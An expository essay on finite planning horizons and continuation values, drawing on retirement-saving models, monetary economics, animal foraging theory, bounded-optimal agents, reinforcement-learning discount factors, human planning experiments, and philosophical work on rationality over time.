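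Caliendo and Aadland's worker is in a worse position to learn, because for thirty years her mistakes look like caution. At 35 she has 26,000 dollars that she had meant to spend by then, and until retirement falls within her planning horizon, she always has more savings than she had planned to have. Her own experience gives her no reason to think she is saving too little, though other people's might. Caliendo and Aadland cite surveys in which people near retirement often say they should have started saving earlier, and evidence from the economist Annamaria Lusardi that the experiences of older siblings and elderly parents affect how far ahead a person plans.

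## When a short horizon gives the lifetime answer

An agent that plans a few periods ahead and ignores everything after that can lose much of the value it could have had over its lifetime. If it adds to each plan's value the true continuation value of the state the plan leads to, it makes the same choices as an agent that plans its whole life, without planning any further ahead.

This follows from Bellman's equation for the food problem, $V_n(x) = \max_c\,[\ln c + V_{n-1}(x-c)]$. The term $V_{n-1}$ is the value of a best choice too, so one can expand it in the same way, and go on until the first $k$ meals appear separately:

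$$V_n(x) = \max_{c_1,\dots,c_k}\big[\ln c_1 + \dots + \ln c_k + V_{n-k}(x - c_1 - \dots - c_k)\big].$$

The left-hand side does not depend on $k$, so an agent that knows the true values gets the same lifetime total and eats the same first meal whether it plans one meal or all of them.

Suppose the agent with 64 units and four periods plans two meals at a time. The food it leaves, $W$, has to last two more periods and is worth $2\ln(W/2)$. Maximising $\ln c_1 + \ln c_2 + 2\ln(W/2)$ gives two meals of 16 units with 32 left over, as in the best lifetime plan. If the agent instead values the leftover food at $\ln W$, as though the food had to provide only one more meal, it divides the 64 units into three equal parts and eats 21.3 in the first period, as it would with a three-period horizon and no continuation value.

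The values an agent gives to leftover food can all be wrong by the same amount without changing what it does, because only the differences between these values affect which plan is best. An agent that values the leftover food at $2\ln W$ overrates every amount by 1.39, but it still eats 16 units.

This agent makes a new plan every period but never changes its mind, because the continuation value already accounts for each period that enters its planning horizon. Na and Xie (2024) make the same point about households that live forever in *Expectations and the UIP Puzzles when Foresight is Limited*. Such a household follows the best plan over an infinite horizon if its expectations are correct and it assigns an exact value to the state at the end of its plan. If the value of a life depends on its shape, the state also has to include the relevant past.

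### When the estimate is wrong

Exact continuation values are rarely available, so it matters how much an error can cost. Suppose an agent multiplies rewards by $\gamma$ for each period of delay, and its estimate of what each state is worth is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$. *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025), a paper on programs that learn to plan, gives $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ as a bound on the loss from looking one step ahead. Its bound for an agent that looks $H$ steps ahead, if the agent can predict the results of its actions perfectly, is

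$$\frac{2\gamma^H\varepsilon}{1-\gamma^H}.$$

The agent scores a plan by adding the rewards of the next $H$ periods to $\gamma^H$ times its estimate for the state it will reach. Each score is therefore wrong by at most $\gamma^H\varepsilon$. At worst, the agent scores the best plan too low and another plan too high, each by that amount, so the plan it picks is worse than the best one by up to $2\gamma^H\varepsilon$. If it carries out the whole plan before making another, it can make such a mistake every $H$ periods, and adding up the discounted losses gives the formula.

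An agent that makes a new plan every period can lose up to $2\gamma^H\varepsilon$ with each new choice, so the same reasoning shows only that its total loss is at most $2\gamma^H\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The table gives both bounds for $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 1$.

| Steps ahead | Bound if the agent completes each plan | Bound if it replans every period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 11.8 |
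| 10 | 1.1 | 7.0 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 2.4 |

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no course of action is worth more than 10, so a bound of 18 guarantees nothing. The bounds describe the worst case, in which the errors always favour the wrong plan.

The food example shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Suppose the 64 units have to last ten periods and the agent always values leftover food at $\ln W$, which greatly undervalues it in the early periods. Planning two meals at a time leaves the agent as well off as eating a steady 3.9 units per period, while planning five at a time is equivalent to a steady 6.2, close to the best possible 6.4.

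For a finite lifetime, *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) studies an agent that saves effort by treating similar states as equivalent, even though their true values differ by up to $\varepsilon$. If the agent calculates values backwards in blocks of $h$ periods, each block adds at most $\varepsilon$ to the error. Over a lifetime of 100 periods, the error in the starting value can reach $100\varepsilon$ with one-period blocks but only $10\varepsilon$ with ten-period blocks.

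A longer plan relies on more predictions, which is a drawback when the agent cannot predict the results of its actions perfectly. *Look Before Leap* (2025) concludes that looking further ahead helps when the error in the estimated values is larger than the error in the agent's model of the world.

### Values learned from experience

Woodford (2018), in *Monetary Policy Analysis when Planning Horizons are Finite*, drew on programs that play chess and go to explain where continuation values might come from. Neither people nor machines can solve these games by backward induction. The best programs work out which positions they can reach in a limited number of moves, score those positions with a value function based on earlier games, and choose the move that leads to the best score. Woodford (2020), in *Stabilization Policy when Planning Horizons are Finite*, explains why the programs need both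 lookahead and a value function. Looking ahead uses the details of the present position, but the computation it requires grows very quickly with the number of moves. A learned value function takes little computation to use, but a program can only learn to value rough descriptions of positions.

Woodford's households manage their money in the same way. In period $t$, a household plans its spending $c$ for that period and the next $k$, so as to maximise

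$$\hat{E}_t\Big[\sum_{\tau=t}^{t+k}\beta^{\tau-t}u(c_\tau) + \beta^{k+1}\,v_t(b_{t+k+1})\Big].$$

Here $u$ is the utility of spending, $\beta$ is the factor by which each period of delay reduces its weight, $b_{t+k+1}$ is the wealth left when the plan ends, $v_t$ is the value the household currently puts on that wealth, and $\hat{E}_t$ is the household's own expectation. The household carries out only the first period of the plan and then plans again.

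It also learns. While planning, it works out how well it would have expected to do with each level of wealth $b$ it might have brought into the period. It calls on this estimate, $v_t^{\text{est}}(b)$, to correct its value function:

$$v_{t+1}(b) = v_t(b) + g\,\big[v_t^{\text{est}}(b) - v_t(b)\big].$$

The number $g$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the household moves towards the new estimate. If its circumstances never change, $v_t$ approaches the true continuation value for an endless life, and the household eventually acts as if it planned for ever.

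This learning can be slow compared with a lifetime. Suppose an agent with a store of food faces a hazard rate of 10%, so that its best policy is to eat a tenth of its stock each period. At first it values $x$ units of leftover food at only $\ln x$, and $g$ is ½. If it plans one meal at a time, it begins by eating 53% of its stock and still eats 19% after ten rounds of learning, though it can expect to live only ten periods. If it plans five meals at a time, it begins by eating 21% and eats 10.6% after ten rounds. People can learn the value of a little money in the bank over many pay days, but they can't learn about old age this way because they go through it only once.

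Past experience is also a poor guide to anything new. Woodford assumes that households consider an announced policy only within their planning horizon, and that their value functions do not respond to announcements about later dates. He applies this to a central bank that promises to keep interest rates low for many years. In the standard model, where everyone foresees all the consequences, the effect on output and inflation grows explosively as the promised period gets longer, which many economists find implausible. With any finite planning horizon, the promise still stimulates the economy, but the effect is limited however long the period is.

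If the low rate is permanent, inflation rises in Woodford's model but eventually falls in every full-foresight solution in which it does not explode. But when a temporary policy ends within everyone's planning horizon, and people have already learned the right values for normal times, his model matches one of the full-foresight solutions.

Woodford and Xie (2019), in *Policy Options at the Zero Lower Bound When Foresight is Limited*, show how far learned values can make up for short plans. In their model, a financial crisis pushes interest rates as low as they can go, and the central bank promises to make up later for any shortfall in prices. People's value functions already reflect this rule if the bank has always followed it, but not if the bank announces it only when the crisis begins. The long-standing rule limits the fall in prices and output considerably better than the newly announced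 one when people plan a few quarters ahead, but hardly any better when they plan five years or more ahead.

Na and Xie cite survey evidence that American households plan no more than two years ahead. That is much shorter than the 15 to 20 years that best fitted the hump in household spending in Caliendo and Aadland's model, which assumes that a worker puts no value on money left at the end of the plan. A household that puts a reasonable value on its remaining wealth could, at age 30, plan only two years ahead and still save for retirement. Estimates of how far ahead people plan therefore depend on what the researcher assumes they think about the years after their plan ends.

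### Values shaped by natural selection

An animal may inherit something that works like a continuation value. McNamara, Houston and Collins, in *Optimality Models in Behavioural Biology*, define the *reproductive value* $V(x,t)$ of an animal in state $x$ at time $t$ as the number of surviving offspring it can expect to produce from then on. The state might be its energy reserves. If an action $u$ produces $B(x,t;u)$ surviving offspring in the next period, then for an animal that behaves optimally

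$$V(x,t) = \max_u \big\{B(x,t;u) + E_u[V(X_{t+1},\,t+1)]\big\}.$$

This is Bellman's equation with offspring in place of utility. It gives biologists a common unit for gains and dangers that otherwise have none. For example, a vole under cover sees food in the open and has a 5% chance of being killed if it goes out. Suppose its expected offspring are 5 with the food and 4.8 without it. The food then adds 0.2 offspring and the danger subtracts 5% of 5, or 0.25, so the vole should stay where it is. If it is hungrier and the figures are 4 and 3, the food adds 1 and the danger subtracts 0.2, so it should go.

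The same currency can make a gamble worthwhile. A small bird has no reserves and needs 10 units of food by dusk to survive the night. It can feed in a place that is sure to give it 8 units, or in one that gives 4 or 12 with equal probability. Both average 8 units, but the bird will die if it takes the sure 8 and has an even chance of surviving if it gambles. If it needed only 7 units, it should take the sure 8. The bird can choose correctly without thinking about tomorrow, as long as the value it puts on its food at dusk rises sharply once it has the amount it needs.

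The bird does better still if it can keep choosing during the day. McNamara and Houston studied a case where two feeding places give the same amount on average, just enough to bring the bird to the level it needs by dusk. If it has to stay at one place all day, it survives half the time. If it can switch, its best rule is to use the more variable place whenever it expects to fall short, and otherwise the steadier one. When the standard deviation of the variable place is three times that of the steady one, this rule raises the bird's chance of survival to 75%.

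The evidence for this theory is mixed. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that the data do not support its predictions about when animals should gamble. They suggest that an animal in a laboratory cannot know that the options will stay the same or that no predator will appear, and so may be solving a different problem from the one the experimenter intended. This explanation may be right, but it makes the theory harder to refute. *Foraging in a non-foraging task* applies the theory to people who must earn a minimum number of points to survive in a game. In its simulations, a poorer environment or a higher minimum makes gambling more attractive to someone trying to survive, whereas someone who only wanted a high average score should ignore risk. The paper argues that maximising survival explains how people's attitudes to risk change with their surroundings.

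Selection, like experience, gives good values only for familiar conditions. McNamara and colleagues expect animals to use simple rules that work well in nature. Many birds prefer to incubate the largest egg, which probably serves them well in the wild, but experimenters can get them to sit on objects too large to be eggs.

### When the end hardly matters

In some problems an agent can do well without estimating continuation values, because its early choices barely depend on the end. Suppose a farmer starts each year with a stock of grain, eats some of it and plants the rest. Planting $y$ units gives a harvest of $8\sqrt{y}$, so she has to plant four times as much to double the harvest. Her utility each year is the logarithm of what she eats, every year counts equally, and she has no use for grain after her last year. Backward induction gives the share of her stock she should eat each year.

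| Years left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share to eat | 100% | 66.7% | 57.1% | 51.6% | 50.05% |

For most of a long life, then, she eats about half. If she starts with 64 units, her stock falls to about 45, then 38, then 35, and settles near 32, of which she eats 16 and plants 16. Her stock moves away from this level only in her last few years. Economists call results of this kind turnpike theorems, after the American word for a toll road. On a long enough journey, the fastest route joins the turnpike early and leaves it late, whatever the destination.

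The end of the farmer's plan has little effect on its beginning. With ten years left, her first meal is 32.03 units. If she wanted to leave grain to her heirs and valued a final harvest of $x$ units at $6\ln x$, her first meal would be 31.94 units. The end matters less the further away it is because of diminishing returns. If she doubles what she plants this year and keeps eating the same share, the next harvest is 41% larger than it would have been, the one after it 19% larger, and the tenth less than 0.1% larger.

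This makes a sliding horizon almost harmless. A farmer who always plans five years ahead and ignores everything later eats 51.6% of her stock every year, and her meals settle at 15.98 units instead of 16. With a two-year horizon, they settle at 14.2.

The store of 64 units has no turnpike because the units keep their full value however long they are stored. The first meal is therefore 16 units if the agent has four periods to live and 6.4 if it has ten. Early choices can be independent of the end only if something, such as diminishing returns or steep discounting, weakens the influence of the distant future. Retirement savings are more like the store than the farm, which may be why a short horizon can do so much harm when saving for retirement.

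McNamara and colleagues describe a similar effect for a bird that has to survive a long winter. When spring is far off, the value of a given level of reserves, relative to full reserves, does not depend on how much of the winter is left or on what reserves will be worth in spring. Under suitable conditions, a bird that looks only one step ahead and uses these relative values follows the fixed rule with the best long-run survival. The starting conditions also stop mattering. Among birds that follow the same fixed rule, the distribution of reserves among survivors settles into a pattern that does not depend on the initial distribution, usually within about two weeks for small birds.

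### Optimal choices that look inconsistent

Choices that are optimal over a lifetime can look incoherent when seen one at a time. Most theories of rational choice require preferences to be *transitive*, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, show that an animal that maximises its fitness can break this rule. An option the animal does not choose now can still affect its choice, because that option may serve as insurance against a run of bad luck.

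A small example shows how this can happen. A bird has two days of winter left, and it survives if it finds food on at least one of them and no hawk catches it. It can feed in three kinds of place:

- A hedge is completely safe, but the bird has only a 20% chance of finding food there.
- A lawn always has food, but a hawk catches the bird there 10% of the time.
- A field is worse than the lawn in both respects. A hawk catches the bird 20% of the time, and if it escapes it finds food only half the time.

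The bird chooses between the same two places on both days. The table shows its chance of surviving if it makes the best choice on the second day.

| Places available | Chance if it starts at the first | Chance if it starts at the second |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge, lawn | 92% | 90% |
| Lawn, field | 81% | 72% |
| Field, hedge | 56% | 52% |

The bird should therefore choose the hedge over the lawn, the lawn over the field, and the field over the hedge. If the alternative to the hedge is the lawn, the bird can look for food in the hedge today and go out to the lawn tomorrow only if it is still hungry. Waiting is too dangerous if the only alternative is the field, because one visit there may not be enough.

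One could reply that a hedge with a lawn nearby and a hedge with only a field nearby are different options, so the bird has no intransitive preferences. It ranks whole courses of action consistently, by its chance of surviving. No one could exploit it with a circular series of trades, since it would object to losing the lawn. But an observer who sees only where the bird goes on the first day would find a cycle in its choices. And if observers may always redescribe options in this way, transitivity rules out very little behaviour.

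The time an option takes can have a similar effect. University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* gives the example of a developer who renovates one house at a time. Suppose house A would bring a profit of 20,000 pounds in two months and house B 40,000 pounds in six. If other good houses are rare and a free month is worth only 3,000 pounds to her, B is better, because after subtracting the value of her time she gains 22,000 pounds from B and 14,000 from A. If a third kind of house often comes up and makes a free month worth 8,000 pounds, she gains 4,000 pounds from A and loses 8,000 on B. The third option makes her choose A over B, even though what she wants hasn't changed.

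*State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* starts from the fact that an option's value depends partly on the chooser's state, so a hungry bird and a well-fed one can rank the same two options differently without either making a mistake.

Some odd choices are still suboptimal when an observer looks at the animal's whole life. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, discuss two explanations for animals' apparently bad decisions. Researchers may have left out something important, as an observer would by ignoring the bird's second day. Or the animal may be following a rule that worked well where it evolved but works badly in the laboratory. They use the dispute over matching to illustrate the second explanation. A pigeon that matches in an experiment may be getting less food than it could,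 even if the same rule would have fed it well in the wild.

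## Planning when thinking is costly

A pigeon that follows a simple rule may get less food than it could, but the rule takes very little computation. The agents in the earlier examples could find their best plan without using any time or computing power. A real agent has limited amounts of both, and its situation changes while it is deciding.

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), describe a chess program that always finds the right move but may take $10^{50}$ times too long. They call such a program calculatively rational because it eventually returns what would have been the best choice when it started thinking, but it would lose on time in a tournament. Someone who tried to compare every course her life could take would have the same problem, because most of her life would pass before she finished.

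### Deciding when to stop

The economist Herbert Simon suggested that real agents often *satisfice*, meaning that they take the first option they find that meets a preset aspiration level. *Rationality within Reason* (Schmidtz 1992) treats satisficing as a rule for when to stop searching. In a cafeteria, a satisficer takes the first meal that is good enough, while an optimiser looks at every meal or stops when she expects further looking to take more time and effort than it is worth. Schmidtz thinks satisficing is often rational for someone who wants her life as a whole to go as well as possible, because spending less time choosing a house or a brand of toothpaste leaves her more time for other goals.

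The two rules can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose a buyer is equally likely to give a house any score from 0 to 100, and each viewing takes effort worth 2 points. If the best house so far scores $x$, one more viewing raises her best score by $(100-x)^2/200$ on average, which equals the effort when $x$ is 80. She therefore does best by taking the first house that scores at least 80. On average she views five houses and gets a score of 90, or 80 after subtracting the effort.

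To work this out, she has to know what houses are on the market and do some calculation, and both take effort too. As Schmidtz says, a person would also have to search for the best stopping point. This could lead to a regress. If she should think only for as long as it is worth the effort, she first has to decide how long that is. That decision also takes thought, so she has to decide how long to spend on it, and so on. Satisficing ends the regress by stopping, but she still needs a way to choose an aspiration level. In this example a rough guess would do, since a level of 70 would still leave her with about 78 points, but she would have to do the calculation to know that.

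### The best program for a machine

The mathematician I. J. Good proposed that agents should maximise expected utility after taking the cost of deliberation into account. Russell and Subramanian object that choosing the best deliberation for a decision is often harder than making the decision. They propose to choose among programs instead. Let $M$ be a machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ the set of programs it can run, and $\mathbf{E}$ the environments it may face, with their probabilities. $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ is the expected utility of everything that happens when the machine runs program $l$ in those environments. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if its program is

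$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}),$$

the program in $\mathcal{L}_M$ with the highest value.

This ends the regress because $V$ already includes the effects of every delay. If a program spends two seconds deciding how long to think, those two seconds count against it like any others, so no higher level of deliberation is left to account for. A best program must also exist, because a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results in tournament chess.

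Nobody knows which program is best, however, and a designer who looks for it has to decide how long to look. The definition sets a standard that a machine can meet, but gives the designer no method for meeting it. Her problem is still easier than the original one, because she can spread the time she spends searching over every decision the program will ever make. People can do something similar by settling in advance how long they will spend on routine choices.

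Russell and Subramanian find the best program in some simple cases. Suppose a mail-sorting machine can read an address by one of three methods, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give results worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the machine always has ten seconds, it should use the slowest method. If its time is equally likely to run out at any moment within the ten seconds, the slowest method finishes only 30% of the time and is worth 0.21 on average, while the 5-second method finishes half the time and is worth 0.25. An uncertain deadline can therefore make a quicker method better, even when the longest possible time is the same.

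### Planning less far with a poor model

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) shows that even an agent with computing power to spare can be wrong to plan as far ahead as it cares about if it has learned how the world works from limited experience.

Suppose a woman can gather berries worth 5 where she is, or walk to one of several valleys, each actually worth 4. Her estimate for each valley is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. If she considers one valley, she goes there by mistake half the time. If she considers ten, at least one almost certainly looks worth 6, so she leaves and gets 4. She would have got 5 if she had considered only the berries where she was. This is a case of *overfitting*, in which a plan fits the errors in the agent's information as well as the facts. Ignoring the valleys is also risky, because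 if they were worth 8, she would get 3 less by staying.

Jiang and colleagues separate the discount factor used to judge an agent's long-run behaviour, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, from a smaller factor $\gamma$ that the agent may use for planning. An agent with $\gamma = 0$ takes the best immediate reward, so only one policy can look optimal to it, whatever it believes about later effects (assuming no ties). As $\gamma$ rises, more policies could look optimal under some belief. With ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could look optimal for a large enough $\gamma$. Errors in the agent's beliefs can therefore change its behaviour in more ways when it plans over a longer horizon.

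If the agent has seen the result of each action in each state $n$ times and knows the rewards, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its loss by the long-run standard is no more than

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}} .$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could look optimal. The first term is the loss from ignoring the future, and it falls to zero as $\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. It grows with $\gamma$ and shrinks as the agent gathers more data, so the best $\gamma$ usually lies between 0 and $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ and rises with experience.

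Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems with ten states and two actions. They judged plans by a long-run discount factor of $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$, a horizon of about 100 periods. The planner learned from between 5 and 50 recorded runs of ten random steps each. On average, the best discount factor for planning lay between 0.4 and 0.65, a horizon of less than three periods. The best factor rose with the amount of data in almost every problem.

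Limited computation can have the same effect as limited data. In another test, the planner had an accurate simulator but could run only 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulations before each move. It always earned the most when it planned to an intermediate depth, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations.

These planners treat their estimates as accurate. If the woman knew how unreliable her estimates were, and that valleys are usually worth about 4, she could lower the most promising ones instead of ignoring them all. That takes more thought, so a short horizon is best seen as a simpler substitute for handling uncertainty properly. How much is lost by using one also depends on the problem. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2024) derive a bound on this loss that falls to zero if the agent's actions do not affect which states come later.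 They argue that short horizons are especially useful when the agent cannot fully observe its situation.

This gives some support to Little's view that a student such as Miguel should choose over short periods, since he knows little about where each choice would lead. It does not cover the possibility that Miguel's values will change, because the planners in these experiments keep the same long-run standard.

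### Households that choose how far to plan

Cottle Hunt and colleagues model how households plan over a whole life when planning takes effort. The households start work at 25, retire at 65 and die at 80. Each year a household chooses a horizon of $h$ years and makes the best spending plan within it, ignoring all income and spending after that. If it spends $c$, its utility for the year is $\ln c - Ah$, where $A$ is the utility it loses for each year it looks ahead.

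Young households plan about 25 years ahead on average, far enough to include their best-paid years. From their mid-30s to their mid-40s, they plan exactly up to retirement. They start to include some of their retirement when it is about 20 years away, and the average household starts planning for nearly all of its remaining life in its late sixties. An extra working year in the plan adds wages to spend, but an extra year of retirement adds only another year to provide for. College graduates, whose wages rise faster, start out planning 29 years ahead, compared with 22 for people who did not finish high school.

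A household keeps to its plan while it plans exactly up to retirement, because its horizon then works like a fixed lifetime. If its horizon instead stays the same length, it changes its plan every year without foreseeing that it will.

The average household saves almost nothing until its early forties, so it retires with much less than if it had planned for its whole life. All the estimates show this shortfall, but they are too far apart to reveal much about its size. In their 2022 abstract, Cottle Hunt and colleagues put the household's wealth at just over half of a full planner's, but they also report that full planners would have 45% more, which implies 69%. In the version they published in 2024, they put it at less than a fifth.

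The cost of planning in the 2022 model is also implausibly high. Cottle Hunt and colleagues chose $A = 0.0754$ partly to make spending peak at 45, as it does in household data. With that value, a 25-year horizon lowers a household's utility each year by as much as an 85% cut in spending would. They mention that people may find retirement painful to think about, but even so, a loss that large can hardly be the burden of making a plan. The zero point of utility also affects which horizon looks best, because a longer plan adds up more years of utility. Measuring spending in smaller units would add the same amount to every year's utility and make longer horizons more attractive.

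Such a high cost affects the model's policy implications. If the government adds a public pension and households keep their old rule for choosing horizons, the least educated gain the equivalent of 1% of their spending. If they adjust their horizons, they plan further ahead on average and lose the equivalent of 7%. In another model with costly planning, Boutros (2022) finds that the best horizon for deciding how to spend a windfall increases with income and wealth.

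### How far ahead people plan

Chess is too complicated for precise estimates of how far ahead players think, and many laboratory tasks are too simple to require thinking far ahead. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a game of intermediate complexity, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board and the first to get four in a row wins. According to *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, which used the same game, there are about $1.2 \times 10^{16}$ unfinished positions, which would take a computer 139 days to check at a billion per second.

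Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted a computational model to people's moves and found that players planned further ahead as they became more skilled and when they had more time for each move. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* uses a similar model, with a setting estimated from people who had played for hours. This model searches about five moves deep in a game that can last 36 moves.

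Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, relate the finding to an old dispute over whether expertise comes mostly from looking ahead or from recognising patterns. The finding suggests that looking ahead plays a real part. But researchers infer search depth from a model that also scores positions, so the estimate depends on how well the model captures what players recognise at a glance.

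Another task makes it easier to control how far ahead people must plan. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people traced a path across a grid on their phones to collect up to eight gems without visiting any point twice. Going to the nearest gem each time works in some problems, but in others it leads to a dead end, and the player has to plan for two to eight gems at once.

Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022), in *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, compared people's planning with an optimal strategy, which maximises the expected utility of the resulting plan minus the total cost of the planning steps. Using mouse-tracking, they found that people adapted to their environment roughly as the optimal model predicted, and that no single rule of thumb explained their behaviour as well. People also departed systematically from the optimum, and Callaway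 and colleagues suggest that further mental limits may explain this. That is possible, but the theory becomes hard to refute if it can add a new limit for every departure.

The experiments support the idea that people decide how much to plan by weighing the effort against the benefit. They are much weaker evidence about how people plan for retirement, because players can see the whole board and soon find out whether they planned well.

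### Must the best program keep to its plans?

Russell and Subramanian's definition ranks programs by their results, so a program can do well without making any plans. If the best program for a machine does make plans, it may keep changing them. A chess program that searches a few moves ahead often abandons the moves it planned, even when its opponent plays as expected, because it has done more calculation. Time consistency allows changes of plan when new information arrives, so whether the program is consistent depends on whether the result of a calculation counts as information. This question arises only for agents with limited computing power, and for them it seems reasonable to count a result as information if the agent could not have predicted it.

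Some changes of plan are predictable, though. The farmer with a five-year horizon always plans to eat 53.3% of her stock next year, then eats 51.6%. She loses almost nothing by this. Always eating half would be better, simpler and consistent, but that rule suits only her farm. On land where doubling what she planted raised the harvest by only 23%, she should eat 70%, and five-year planning would give 70.2%. A farmer who may have to work many kinds of land could therefore reasonably prefer five-year planning to any fixed share, despite the small changes of plan.

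A learner that follows Jiang and colleagues' advice will also change its weights predictably. As long as it uses a single $\gamma$, its weights are geometric and do not by themselves cause it to change its plans. But the best $\gamma$ rises with experience, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 changes the relative weight of every pair of future dates. The learner can foresee that it will become more patient, yet using the higher $\gamma$ now would usually make it worse off by its own long-run standard.

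A bounded optimum therefore need not be time consistent, but the definition limits how much its inconsistency can lower its performance. If the machine can run another program that avoids the inconsistency and does better overall, the first program was not optimal. The agent that always means to stop next time is not optimal where such choices are common, because a program that stops at once is simpler and scores higher. Where such choices are rare, the best program could still have this flaw, since $V$ is an average over all the environments the machine may face.

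The households in Cottle Hunt and colleagues' model, by contrast, choose each year the horizon whose plan looks best that year, even if another way of choosing would serve them better over a whole life. When the government adds a pension, for example, households at every level of education would be better off keeping their old rule for choosing horizons. Their choices may therefore fall short of the bounded optimum, and a rule that takes little thought, such as saving a tenth of every wage from the age of 25, might do better still.

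## Does rationality make demands across time?

A bounded-optimal program may keep changing its plans as long as its results are good. Some philosophers hold people to a further standard, by which repeatedly changing one's mind can be irrational even if each change is acceptable at the time.

Suppose Ana finds law and medicine equally attractive. Each takes four years of training, and neither faculty gives credit for earlier attempts. She starts law, switches to medicine after a year, goes back to law a year later, and keeps switching until she runs out of money at 30. She has learned nothing new about either career, and each September she had as good a reason to choose one as the other. But she has not qualified in either, which she has always thought the worst outcome.

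Ana's switches are hard to criticise because she cannot compare the two careers precisely. If she valued them exactly equally, a year of law would break the tie, since she would then be three years from becoming a lawyer and four from becoming a doctor. But when two options are non-comparable, a further consideration in favour of one can leave them non-comparable, as Bratman (2017) points out in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*. A year's head start therefore need not settle which career she should choose. Each switch is permissible, and the question is whether the whole series breaks a requirement that no single switch breaks.

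### Prudence and the self-interest theory

Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that the reasons we will have later give us reasons to act now. If a woman will have a reason to speak Italian when she is in Rome next month, she has a reason to start learning it now, even if she has no present wish to. In Nagel's view, someone who recognises such a future reason but gives it no weight today fails to see the present as just one time among others in her life.

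According to the self-interest theory, as Parfit describes it in *Rationality and Time*, each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for herself, and she should give equal weight to all parts of her future. Parfit tests the theory on Proximus, an imaginary man who cares more about the near future simply because it is near. Proximus knows the facts, thinks clearly and does not regret his bias. He often postpones a pain even though this makes it much worse.

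The best objection to Proximus is that a pain is no less painful for being further in the future. But a pain is also no less painful for being someone else's, and the self-interest theory allows people to care less about other people's pain. Its defenders therefore cannot use this objection without undermining their own view. They could say that it matters who suffers and not when, but they would need an argument for this.

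Parfit also thinks timing may sometimes matter. A man wakes up in hospital and cannot remember whether he has had his operation. Either he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday, which a drug has made him forget, or he will have one hour of it later today. Most people in his place would hope for the ten hours. Most would also prefer five remembered hours yesterday to two yesterday and one still to come, so the preference does not depend on forgetting. If it is reasonable to care less about past pain, it is harder to explain why caring less about distant pain is irrational. Caring less about past pain does not seem to depend on being unable to change it, since a prisoner who is certain to face torture this afternoon cannot change that either, and he would still be greatly relieved to have it behind him.

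In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit contrasted the self-interest theory with a rival, the *present-aim theory*, according to which each person has most reason to do what would best achieve her present aims. An impartial morality requires her to be neutral between people and between times, while the present-aim theory allows her to favour both herself and the present. The self-interest theory allows her to favour herself but not the present, a combination Parfit thought hard to justify. A present-aim theorist need not approve of everything people want, since on one version of the theory some aims are irrational in themselves.

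In his 2024 survey *Rationality and Time Bias*, Podgorski concludes that most of the major arguments on both sides have serious weaknesses. He discusses only preferences about the timing of a person's own pleasures and pains. In one example, Garfield would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday than with anaesthetic on a Monday. It is hard to show that even this preference is irrational. Calling it arbitrary is a criticism only if preferences need reasons, which followers of David Hume deny. Calling it imprudent does not show that it is irrational, because people who put others first are also imprudent, and few would call them irrational. If rationality requires only *some* concern for one's own welfare, Garfield can have that and still care more about avoiding pain on Mondays. Podgorski suggests that the case against every kind of time bias may depend on the case against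 Garfield's, and that direct intuitions about examples may be the best evidence.

Ana has no time bias. She gives equal weight to every part of her future and takes next year's reasons into account today. Each September, prudence and self-interest both require her to finish one of the courses, but not any particular one. If there is a requirement against her switching, it must have another source.

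### Keeping to an earlier decision

Bratman's example is a young man, described by Jean-Paul Sartre, who has to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. The man decides to stay, then thinks again and decides to fight, although he considers the two options non-comparable throughout. Bratman credits this problem to Broome's *Are Intentions Reasons* (2001).

The young man governs himself on both occasions, because each time he acts on something he values and does not think outweighed. But Bratman argues that governing oneself over time also requires one's choices to connect as the steps of a plan do. He compares this with people acting together. When two friends paint a house, each intends that they paint it partly because the other intends it too, and each fits her work to the other's. Similarly, when Ana starts law, she expects to finish because she will still intend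 to next year, and if she continues then, she will be following through on what she intends now. Ana's later decisions cannot influence her earlier ones, however, so Bratman finds a closer match in a cathedral built over several generations. Ana resembles a series of builders who each lay new foundations instead of adding to the old ones.

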